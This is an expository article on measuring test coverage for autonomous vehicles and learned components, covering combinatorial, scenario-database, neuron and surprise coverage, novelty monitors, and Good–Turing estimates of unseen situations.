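For decades, software testers have measured coverage by recording which lines or branches of a program their tests have executed. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) points out that such measures cannot reveal situations that nobody wrote code for. If a robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, testers can try all three and still not realise that it has no sensible plan for snow. *Input Space Coverage Matters* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that testers should measure the inputs tried as well as code coverage.

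Alexander and colleagues proposed counting situations in the outside world and worked through an example with a simulated car. They first chose two factors, the shape of a junction and the type of road user the car meets there.

Next they divided each factor into values. They rounded each road's direction to the nearest of four compass directions, because roads can meet at any angle. Each compass direction either has a road or does not, which gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 possible shapes, from a dead end to a crossroads. They chose four types of road user: car, bicycle, heavy goods vehicle and pedestrian.

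They then decided what to combine. Requiring the car to meet each shape and each type of road user gives a list of 15 + 4 = 19 items. Requiring it to meet each type of road user at each shape gives 15 × 4 = 60. The longer list is more useful, because a car could meet the shorter list's requirements for lorries and crossroads without ever meeting a lorry at a crossroads.

Finally, they had to define when to tick a box. They suggested that the car "meets" another road user only if it has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule, for example by changing course to keep a safe distance. They also preferred to count after each run instead of before it, because a simulated map may contain a lorry and a T-junction without the car ever encountering the two together. Similarly, a road log showing that a car drove through a district with a school does not necessarily mean that it met any schoolchildren.

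Even a system with 60 ticks could still have faults. Alexander and colleagues imagined a car whose software ignores the length of other vehicles. At one junction, the car times its turn to follow a lorry's and pulls out while the lorry's rear wheels are still swinging across. The fault appears only if the two vehicles approach from particular directions at particular times, but the box can be ticked without meeting these conditions, for example when a lorry arrives from another road.

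Any tester who puts two situations in the same class assumes that the system will behave the same way in both, or at least fail in the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this the *uniformity hypothesis*, and they thought a coverage figure unconvincing without some theory to support it. The theory might be based on the kinds of situation that have caused problems for similar systems, or on an abstract model of how robots make decisions. Wiesbrock adapted the hypothesis for learned components, which rarely behave identically in any two situations. He proposed dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it, though he admitted that hardly anyone could do this systematically.

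### Combinations of two, three or more factors

The eight five-level factors mentioned earlier have 390,625 combinations, too many to cover. *Combinatorial testing* requires covering only every combination of levels within each small group of factors, whatever the levels of the other factors.

Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, describe how to measure the coverage of any existing set of tests. A tester picks a number t, often 2 or 3, and lists every combination of values that can occur for each group of t factors. *Total t-way coverage* is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test.

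Suppose a car's operating conditions have three factors with two values each: light (0 for day, 1 for night), road surface (0 for dry, 1 for wet) and pedestrians (0 for absent, 1 for present). Three digits then describe a situation, so 011 means a wet road by day with pedestrians. Each of the three pairs of factors has four combinations of values, which makes 12 value pairs, and there are eight complete triples.

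| Record | Single values met | Pairs met | Triples met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests: 000, 011, 101, 110 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Any number of miles in 000 and 001 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

Four short tests cover all 12 pairs, while a million miles of dry daytime driving, with and without pedestrians, cover 5. The four tests include a pedestrian at night, a pedestrian on a wet road, and a wet road at night, but never a pedestrian on a wet road at night (111). A system can therefore have full pairwise coverage and no experience of what may be the most dangerous situation on the list.

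Kuhn and colleagues also define a stricter measure, *simple t-way coverage*, which counts a group of t factors only when the tests include every combination of their values. In their example, four tests of a program with four two-valued inputs include 19 of the 24 value pairs, so total coverage is 79%. The tests include all four combinations for only two of the six pairs of inputs, so simple coverage is 33%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the value of t and the definition used.

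The reduction in tests is largest when the list of factors is long. The eight five-level factors have only 700 value pairs, and a single test covers 28 of them. Covering all the pairs takes at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 25 combinations and each test can include only one. Covering all triples takes at least 125. Both minimums are far below the 390,625 possible combinations of all eight factors.

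Tests designed for other reasons often cover many pairs too. Kuhn and colleagues developed their measures for spacecraft software. Testers had written over 7,000 tests for each of three systems without trying to cover combinations of input values. One system had 82 input variables, most with two possible values, giving about 2 × 10^25 possible combinations across all the variables. Its tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs.

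How large t should be depends on how many factors combine to trigger a failure. Slides from NIST (2023) quote an explanation of one failure in which a vehicle's sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun. NIST counts these as three factors. In other slides, NIST (2024) counts four factors in a crash explained partly by the height of a trailer and its position across the road. Tests that covered only pairs of factors could have missed both failures. The counts are approximate, though, because they depend on which circumstances the person explaining the failure chose to mention.

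Ordinary driving also covers combinations of conditions, but in no planned order. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) models driven miles as a random sequence of scenarios drawn from the ODD according to how often each occurs. On a proving ground, by contrast, a tester can choose a specific combination, such as a pedestrian on a wet road at night.

### Coverage of a scenario database

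Many developers build their tests from recordings of real traffic. Software cuts the recordings into scenarios, sorts them into categories such as "cut-in in front of the vehicle", and adds tags such as "truck" or "actor on the left". De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, distinguished whether the scenarios cover the ODD from whether they cover everything relevant in the original recordings.

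*Tag-based coverage* addresses the ODD. Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and let n be the number of examples that the developer wants of each pairing. Then:

tag coverage(n) = sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all pairings ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The minimum prevents common scenarios from compensating for rare ones. If n is 10, a pairing with 100,000 examples contributes 10, the same as a pairing with 10. The tags should come from the ODD description. If the ODD follows ISO 34503, de Gelder and colleagues suggest taking the tags from its companion standard, ISO 34504.

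The other three metrics address the recordings. *Time-based coverage* checks each instant t, where M(t) is the number of scenarios under way:

time coverage(n) = sum of min(n, M(t)) over all instants ÷ (n × number of instants)

*Actor-based coverage* checks the surrounding vehicles, with "relevant" defined by the developer, for instance as coming within 50 metres:

actor coverage = relevant actors that appear in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant actors

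*Actor-over-time coverage* is the average, across actors, of the share of each actor's relevant time during which some scenario includes it. This accounts for cases where, for example, an actor is nearby for a minute but belongs to a scenario only for the last second, when it is far away.

The researchers tried the metrics on HighD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated almost 110,000 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under study, extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, and applied 18 tags to them.

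Tag coverage was 100% for n = 10, so each of the 180 pairings had at least ten examples, but the counts were very uneven. Following a vehicle at steady speed accounted for 102,308 scenarios, and merging into an occupied lane accounted for 819. The rarest pairing, a lane change with a vehicle behind while another vehicle moved to the right, had 12. For n = 100, coverage was 100% for only some of the tags.

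Time coverage was lower. For about 25% of the time, the vehicle under study was in none of the ten categories, often because nobody was around it. The researchers calculated that adding a category for having no vehicle in front would bring time coverage to 100%. Actor coverage was complete only for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. It fell when they included vehicles in adjacent lanes or behind, because few of the categories involved those vehicles.

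The 18 tags described only the types of vehicle, their positions and what they were doing, not the weather, light or layout of the road. Tag coverage could therefore have been 100% for a collection recorded entirely in sunshine. So could time coverage, which depends only on whether somebody has categorised what is in the recordings. Because coverage of the data can be high when coverage of the ODD is low, a developer who quotes one percentage has to state which it is.

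The two aims can also conflict. Covering more of what is in the recordings usually means adding categories, and the new ones tend to be rare, so it becomes harder to collect n examples of each with every tag. De Gelder and colleagues left it to future work to decide what values are high enough. They also noted that their metrics cannot detect details missing from the recordings, such as the path of a vehicle that the camera missed, or differences between the ODD and the conditions that the system encounters in service.

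HighD also records human drivers. Its coverage shows which situations a developer can turn into tests, but an automated system gains experience of those situations only by running the tests.

A category such as "cut-in" still contains infinitely many cases, since the gap and the difference in speed can take any value. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023) extended ODD coverage to the cases within a category in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*. They assume the developer knows how the parameters of each scenario are distributed. A clustering algorithm then groups similar cases and selects a limited number to test, which significantly reduced the number of scenarios required in their study. They also added a risk measure for urban junctions that predicts where other road users will go. It outperformed time to collision,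 a common measure of how soon two vehicles would hit each other.

They demonstrated the method on one junction with simplified traffic. Its main requirement is a known distribution for every parameter, which is easy to obtain for the gaps between cars on a busy motorway but hard to obtain for rare events. Clustering also cannot solve the problem of scale. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Amersbach and Winner found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios statistically required for highly automated vehicles and the number developers can feasibly compute.

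### Why a high percentage can mislead

Leaving out a factor raises coverage. In the example with three factors, four tests covered all 12 value pairs. Suppose somebody then notices that all four tests took place in warm weather, and adds temperature as a fourth two-valued factor. There are now 24 pairs, of which the tests include 18, so coverage falls from 100% to 75% even though the car's experience has not changed. The new figure may also be too high, because there may be a fifth factor that nobody has noticed yet.

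The width of the bins has a similar effect. Suppose a drone's ODD permits winds of up to 20 knots, and the drone has flown in every wind from 0 to 12 knots.

| Bin width | Bins met | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 5 knots | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 1 knot | 12 of 20 | 60% |

If the drone loses control at 14 knots, as in the earlier example, the 10-knot and 5-knot bins both hide the problem, because a flight at 12 knots counts as covering the bin that contains 14. The 1-knot bins show that 14 knots is untested, but narrow bins become impractical when there are several factors. Alexander and colleagues recommended at least eight compass directions for real junctions, and possibly 16. With four types of road user, eight directions would mean 1,020 boxes instead of 60, and 16 would mean 262,140. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites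 a complaint that existing methods give no systematic way to decide what coverage would be meaningful.

Coarse bins can also hide differences in risk between groups of people. Wiesbrock imagined a train that must detect people on the track and may miss at most one in 100 million. Suppose it misses one in 10 billion people with light skin, but one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, so a single class for "person on the track" would not show that the system misses people in one group 200 times as often as in the other.

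Most coverage measures accept a single encounter as enough by default, which is very weak evidence. By the method described earlier for failure-free miles, the upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is 95% after one successful encounter, 26% after ten and 3% after 100. Reducing it to 1% in each of the 60 junction boxes would take 299 successes per box, or 17,940 altogether. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a measure in which experts can weight conditions so that important combinations need more examples before they count as covered. This makes the requirement more sensible, but it then depends on the weights the experts choose.

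Coverage also does not depend on how the system behaved. A robotaxi that has driven in every condition class has a coverage of 100%, even if it hit something in each class or its safety driver took over each time.

Labelling errors also distort the figure. De Gelder and colleagues noted that software inflates coverage when it detects scenarios that did not occur and reduces it when it misses real ones. Using a vehicle's own perception system to label its log adds a further risk. If the system fails to recognise a pedestrian at night, the log may contain neither the encounter nor the failure.

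A composite score also depends on which dimensions it includes and how it weights them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates tools that generate test scenarios with an "ODD Coverage Score". It awards between 0.10 and 1.00 for each of six dimensions, including road types, pedestrians and cyclists, and regional traffic rules, and averages them with equal weights. A tool with the lowest mark for pedestrians and cyclists and top marks in every other dimension would score 85 out of 100, but it might be almost useless for testing a delivery robot that works on pavements.

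### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The best evidence comes from ordinary software and is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues report that testers find rapidly fewer additional faults once they combine more than two factors. This supports covering pairs of factors first and suggests diminishing returns from covering larger combinations.

But they also describe an experiment in which researchers planted 128 faults in five programs and compared ways of choosing tests. One was *base choice*, in which the tester sets every input to a usual value and then changes one input at a time. This covers 75% of the value pairs when each input has two values, but only 36% when each has five. Yet it found as many faults as tests that a tool had generated to cover every pair, and it needed fewer tests. The result shows that higher coverage does not always find more faults, but it does not show that pairs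 are unimportant, because planted faults may be easier to trigger than the ones that survive in a finished product.

How testers reach a given coverage also matters. Alexander and colleagues cited several demonstrations that letting a computer generate tests solely to satisfy a coverage criterion produces poor tests, which meet the criterion in the easiest possible way. For example, a test could cover the situation of meeting a bicycle at a crossroads by having a simulated car give way to one that is barely moving. They thought coverage more valuable as a check on tests designed for other reasons, because a gap in coverage shows what the designers forgot. They had no experimental results for situation coverage itself when they wrote, but expected studies to show that it finds faults efficiently. They proposed testing this by planting faults in a robot's software, but doubted that any such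 experiment could show that situation coverage is adequate for safety-critical claims.

Finding faults is also a different task from estimating how often a system will fail. A test set that includes every combination equally often represents conditions of use in which all of them are equally common. In the example of the two cities, a developer who tested the four condition classes for equal distances would measure 6.5 failures per million miles, well above the true rate in either city. Wiesbrock objects that the results of combinatorial testing of learned components have no connection to the intended place of use unless somebody supplies the frequency of each combination there. A developer looking for faults, however, would benefit more from testing for a third of a million miles in the rain at night than for the same distance on dry roads by day.

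### Systems whose situations nobody can list

All these methods assume that somebody can list the operating conditions. For a car, the list is long and imperfect, but roads, weather and traffic are at least familiar. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines systems for which this assumption is much weaker. An *agentic* system pursues a goal by choosing its own sequence of steps. In June 2026, for example, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

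After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues concluded that established methods can work without a full list of behaviours in advance, provided the space of possible behaviour has boundaries or divisions clear enough for a sample to represent the whole. Agentic systems are less likely to meet this condition because they choose their own sources and tools, retain memory from earlier sessions, and use each output as the input to the next step. An agent that can choose among 10 tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, even if every tool always returns the same result. In practice the results vary, and the agent may gain access to tools or subordinate agents that did not exist when testers listed its possible behaviours.

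Richard and colleagues found no support in the documented record for broad claims about how such a system will behave. They thought that narrower claims were still possible if the methods behind them mature. These could concern a bounded mission envelope, which is a specified set of tasks and conditions, or an executable constraint, which is a limit that software enforces while the agent runs. For instance, a developer could restrict an agent to six approved databases and three types of request, and block everything else. Testers could cover the resulting 18 combinations many times over. The developer would then have to show that the block works, since the coverage figure applies only while the agent stays within those combinations.

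## Measuring what a machine-learned component has seen

A learned component works from patterns in its input data, not from the conditions on a tester's list. Training adjusts a camera-based pedestrian detector to use whatever patterns in the pixel values help it give the right answer. If most pedestrians in the training images stood on pale pavement, the detector may rely partly on the pale background and miss someone on dark tarmac. Both scenes belong to the condition class "pedestrian, dry, day", so a coverage table based on such classes would show no gap.

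Code coverage does not measure what a neural network has seen, because the network runs much the same code for every image. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues note in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (2024) that the structural test criterion for life-critical aviation software does not fit neural networks, where the input is what matters.

The distance between two scenes also depends on how it is measured. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe comparing images by their pixels, by compressed descriptions of them, or by the outputs of the network's *neurons*, the small units that each compute one number. Two images can look almost identical to a person and still produce very different neuron outputs, as happens with *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Images that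 look very different to a person can also produce similar neuron outputs.

### Comparing the training data with the conditions of use

A small driving simulation might include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads under sunny skies but never snow under sunny skies. This example comes from Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure that finds such gaps by comparing two data sets. It counts combinations of values, as in combinatorial testing, but it compares the training data with the data from actual use instead of with every possible combination:

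coverage difference = combinations in the usage data that are missing from the training data ÷ all combinations in the usage data

A result of 0 means that the training data include every combination found in use, and 1 means that they include none.

Suppose a detector's training images show an empty dry road by day, a pedestrian on a wet road by day, and an empty dry road at night. In use, the detector encounters an empty dry road by day and a pedestrian on a dry road at night. Each individual value in the usage data also appears in the training images, but two of the six pairs of values (a pedestrian at night and a pedestrian on a dry road) are missing from training. The coverage difference is 2/6, or 33%.

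Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, applied the measure to a network that detects aircraft in overhead images. They trained it on about 22,000 images of Southern California and tested it on about 10,000 of Northern California. For each image they recorded 12 measures of colour and brightness, sorted each measure into three bins, and paired each bin with the label "plane" or "no plane", which gave 72 possible pairs. The northern images contained 67 of these pairs, eight of which (12%) were missing from the southern images. All eight involved planes, so the training set lacked images of planes in certain ranges of colour and brightness. The network was 93% accurate on the northern images, short of the 98% the researchers wanted.

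They then found 157 northern images with combinations of five factors that the southern set lacked, and moved them into the training data. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97%, compared with 95% after moving 157 random images. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because moving the unusual images also took them out of the test. If the original network had misclassified all 157, removing them would have raised its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points without retraining, which is most of the two-point gap.

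Cody, Lanus and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by each of several angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map of 25 regions. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

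| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

A developer would want to check the third column before deployment, because it shows how much of the network's input is new to it. But that column barely changed while accuracy collapsed. The last column did track accuracy, but it counts familiar pairs that no longer appear, and their absence cannot cause errors. This column probably reflects how far rotation had moved the images across the map.

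The measure was more useful for sorting individual images. At 45°, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training and 18% of the others. But its accuracy on the first group fell from 96% at 15° to 21% at 90°, so the network can misclassify most images even when all their pairs appeared in training.

In early trials without the map, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. The three factors that a person would name (digit, loop and ink) hardly change when an image rotates, so they did not capture the rotation that was causing the errors. The researchers knew the cause because they had rotated the images themselves, but a developer whose detector fails in a new city may not know why.

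Linking recorded conditions to measured performance is a more direct way to find weak spots. In *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025), Flowers, Franck and colleagues varied the season, time of day and location of the training images and measured how well the resulting models performed. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which new images would help most. Using these predictions to collect images improved performance more than choosing the conditions at random, including in finding aeroplanes in aerial images.

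### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure that looks inside the network. *Neuron coverage* treats a neuron as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

The idea of neuron coverage came from code coverage. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line of code they never run, and a test set that never activates a neuron may likewise have missed part of what the network learned.

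Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the activation threshold. In *DeepXplore*, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100% of neurons, and reports that unusual inputs could still reveal failures after coverage was complete.

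Other researchers questioned whether neuron coverage had anything to do with finding faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples, which would have exposed errors whether or not coverage increased. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this by modifying methods for generating adversarial examples to also increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural-looking images and test sets that favoured some of the network's possible answers over others. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided tool and found that the networks' quality did not improve in line with coverage.

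Cody and Lanus offered their digit experiment as a rebuttal to critics of coverage measures. But they measured combinations of input features, not neuron activity, so their results do not rebut criticisms of neuron coverage.

Later measures used more information from the neurons. One of them, Neural Coverage (2023), adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues showed that adding tests can reduce the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To avoid this, the original method ignored any test that lowered the score, but the result then depended on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

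They also planted faults in 101 copies of a network. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of the faulty copies, while a set of slightly perturbed images, which the Neural Coverage paper had assumed to be weaker, exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the perturbed images were better, but it does not support the assumption that they were weaker. Kim and colleagues recommended judging such measures by whether they help testers find varied and preferably real faults, and noted that nobody had yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real neural-network faults.

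### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed *surprise adequacy* in 2019 to measure how differently a network responds to a new input than to its training data. It has two main versions, and both start with the input's *activation trace*, a(x), the list of outputs from a chosen group of neurons when the network processes input x.

The likelihood version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. If f is that density, then:

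surprise(x) = −log f(a(x))

The sparser the training traces are around a(x), the higher the surprise.

The distance version suits networks that sort inputs into classes. Let x₁ be the training input with the nearest trace to a(x) among those in the class that the network assigned to x. Let x₂ be the training input from any other class whose trace is nearest to that of x₁. Then:

surprise(x) = distance from a(x) to a(x₁) ÷ distance from a(x₁) to a(x₂)

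If the first distance is 2 and the second is 8, the surprise is 0.25, and x is well within its class. If they are 6 and 4, the surprise is 1.5. In that case, x is further from the nearest example in its class than that example is from another class, so the network's answer is less trustworthy.

*Surprise coverage* divides the range of surprise values into buckets and reports the share that contain at least one test input. If there are 20 buckets between 0 and 2, and test inputs fall into 13 of them, the coverage is 65%. Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester has to choose an upper limit, and raising it from 2 to 4 without adding buckets would change the score. A test input can also be too surprising. A camera image of pure static, for example, might be very surprising but would reveal little about driving. According to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled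 Systems* (2023), a surprising test input should differ from the training examples, but not too much from the distribution of the training data.

### A test on whole driving systems

Most of this research examined networks that classify one image at a time. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2024) wanted measures for a complete driving system, whose testers often cannot access the network or its training data. They also noted that studies had not found a significant correlation between neuron or surprise coverage and fault detection.

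The study used two existing collections of simulated scenarios. The first contained 28,964 scenarios for Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, on roads modelled on San Francisco. A scenario in this collection counted as a failure if the vehicle collided or did not keep a safe distance. The second contained 5,639 scenarios for testing lane keeping, where failure meant leaving the permitted driving area. About 45% of the scenarios in each collection ended in failure.

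Their method selects the scenario features that best predict failure and uses them to place every scenario on a two-dimensional map, with failures separated from passes as far as possible. They took three measurements from the map:

- the total area that the scenarios occupy
- coverage, which is that area as a share of the area that feasible scenarios could occupy
- the area in which failures outnumber passes

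They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each collection, with a preset share of failures between 5% and 75%, and checked how strongly each measurement correlated with the number of failures. The area dominated by failures had a strong and statistically significant correlation in both collections. Coverage had a moderate correlation that was not significant, and total area had a very weak one. Shannon's index, an established diversity measure, correlated positively with failures in one collection and negatively in the other.

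The strong result is less impressive than it sounds because the measurement and the number it is supposed to predict are partly the same thing. A sample with more failures will usually have a larger area dominated by failures. Testers can also calculate the measurement only after running the scenarios, when they already know how many failed. It may still show whether the failures are all of one kind or spread across many, which a count cannot.

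Neelofar and Aleti fixed the number of failures in each sample, so their weak result for coverage does not show whether covering more situations helps testers find faults. Their map also takes its boundaries from the most extreme scenarios in the collection, which makes it a poor denominator for measuring coverage, for the same reason that an ODD derived from recorded operation is.

### Flagging unfamiliar input in operation

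While the system is operating, a monitor can also measure how far each new input is from the training data and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. The vehicle can then slow down, stop or request human help.

An input can be unfamiliar to a learned component and still lie inside its ODD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) distinguishes novelties, which can lie inside the domain specified for a component, from outliers, which lie outside it. In its example of a flight envelope, some combinations of speed and altitude are outliers even though they occur while the component is operating. An ODD check based on speed and altitude would detect these outliers, but detecting a novelty requires a comparison with the training data.

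Cody and colleagues, who trained the aircraft detector, set their threshold by dividing the southern images into several parts and measuring the distances between them. Northern images were meant to raise an alarm if they were further from the southern set than its parts were from each other. On the scale they used, a lower score means a greater distance. The southern parts averaged −11.8 and the northern images −12.1, a small difference compared with the spread within each group. Planes that the network missed averaged −11.08, clearly further from the training data than planes it detected, which averaged −8.70. But images in which it wrongly reported a plane averaged −10.10, almost the same as images it correctly reported as empty, at −9.97. They gave no alarm rates for a particular threshold, but these averages suggest that the monitor would have been better at catching missed planes than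 false detections.

The table below shows alarm rates for two monitoring rules in the digit experiment. The strict rule flags every image with at least one pair of values that is missing from the training data. The wide rule, which Cody and colleagues also tried, flags every image in any region of the map that contains at least one such image. The percentages are approximate because they come from the team's image counts and rounded accuracies.

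| Rotation | Rule | Images flagged | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | Strict | 2% | 93% | 1% |
| 15° | Wide | 29% | 55% | 28% |
| 45° | Strict | 17% | 75% | 7% |
| 45° | Wide | 68% | 26% | 60% |
| 90° | Strict | 32% | 65% | 16% |
| 90° | Wide | 86% | 15% | 89% |

The network had trained only on upright images, and all of these were rotated. The strict rule still failed to flag 68% of the images at 90°. The wide rule caught most of the errors at that angle but also flagged 89% of the correct answers, so it was no better than flagging the same number of images at random.

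A real monitor might do worse, because the digit and loop factors came from each image's correct label, which the system does not know in operation. It would have to use the network's own answer, which is wrong in the cases the monitor needs to catch. A monitor that uses the network's activation traces might do better than this crude one, which uses only four simple factors. The rates illustrate what a developer needs to measure, but they do not represent novelty detectors in general.

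### What the measures contribute to a safety case

Coverage difference describes the data, not how well the network performs. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) likewise defines deployment coverage risk as a limitation of the data and not of a particular classifier. A large difference can still undercut a safety case, because it shows that the developer is relying on the network in situations absent from its training. A small difference removes that objection but does not show that the network works. The method in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) also assesses data rather than performance. It checks whether simulated near-collisions between aircraft match the expected distribution of conditions, and then whether any combinations of conditions are missing.

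Neuron coverage and surprise coverage depend on the network but, like coverage of operating conditions, do not measure whether it performs correctly. Given the negative results for neuron coverage, a high score should carry almost no weight in a safety case.

A very small test set can also get a good score. Kim and colleagues grouped 10,000 test images into 40 clusters and found that 40 images, one from each cluster, represented the diversity of the whole set by that measure. But if a network classified all 40 correctly, the upper confidence bound on its error rate would be about 7%, compared with 0.03% if it classified all 10,000 correctly.

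Distance from the training data becomes evidence about safety when a developer also measures how often the network fails at each distance. A monitor's miss rate is especially useful because it measures how many errors would pass without an alarm. Among the 10,000 digits rotated by 15°, the strict rule would have let through about 390 errors and the wide rule about 285, but the wide rule would have sent 2,873 images to a human. A safety case could use such figures for a system that meets the same kind of unfamiliar input in service, but miss rates measured on rotated images would not show how the monitor performs in fog.

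## Estimating how much remains unseen

A coverage figure compares the record of a system's experience with a list of situations, so it leaves out any situation that nobody listed. The record still gives some indication of how much is missing. If a fleet has met many kinds of situation only once, there are probably many others it has not met yet. Statisticians use this idea to estimate how often a system will meet something new and how many kinds remain unseen.

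### The chance that the next encounter is new

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has logged 100,000 encounters, and analysts have sorted them into kinds, as in the scenario databases described earlier. In the log, 120 kinds appear once, 45 appear twice and the rest appear more often. The *Good–Turing estimate* is:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all encounters

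For this fleet, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 120/100,000, or 0.12%. The formula works because 120 of the 100,000 logged encounters are each the only one of their kind, so each would have been new to a fleet that had logged the other 99,999. The next encounter will be compared with 100,000 encounters instead of 99,999, so its chance of being new is almost the same.

*Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, traces the approach to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on breaking the German Enigma code in the Second World War.

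If the fleet has 50,000 encounters a day in service, about 60 a day will at first be of kinds missing from the log. Chance variation in the counts gives a 95% range of roughly 46 to 74. The daily number falls as the cars meet the missing kinds and analysts add them to the log.

### The number of missing kinds

The 0.12% is the share of encounters that the missing kinds account for, and it could come from a few kinds or from thousands. The *Chao1* estimate, which ecologists use to count undiscovered species, gives a minimum number. If f₁ kinds appear once and f₂ appear twice in n encounters, then:

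unseen kinds ≥ (n − 1)/n × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

For the robotaxi fleet, the estimate is 120² ÷ 90, or 160 unseen kinds. The fleet could easily, by chance, have seen 110 kinds once and 50 twice, and the estimate would then have been 121.

The formula gives the expected number of unseen kinds only if all kinds are equally common. Otherwise the true number is higher, because very rare kinds hardly ever appear in the log. For example, another 1,000 kinds that each turn up once in 100 million encounters would together add about one kind seen once to the log and none seen twice. The estimate would rise from 160 to 163, although almost 1,000 more kinds would remain unseen.

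### Species discovery in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these ecological methods to *fuzzers*, programs that generate millions of inputs in search of one that crashes the software. Each input corresponds to an animal an ecologist catches, and the input's path through the code corresponds to the animal's species. Testers need such estimates because, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out, they cannot analyse a real program's code to work out which parts are reachable.

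Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used software library for reading images. The estimated totals in this table come from applying his formula to his counts.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Estimated total paths | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 6,371 | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | about 5,200 | 98% |
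| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 | 99.7% |

The 98% estimate was too high. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found about 300 more paths, so it had found at most 94% after one day. This error is unsurprising because the estimated total is a minimum, which makes the estimated share found a maximum. However, the total estimated after 12 hours was 18% higher than the final one, probably because fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code instead of sampling at random. Böhme also fuzzed six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that, despite this bias, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

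The Good–Turing estimate was much steadier than the time since the last discovery, which the fuzzer displayed by default. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, but the estimated wait for one was only about a minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait had grown to 15 minutes. A robotaxi developer that reports how long ago its cars last encountered something new has the same problem, since one lucky or unlucky day can drastically change the figure.

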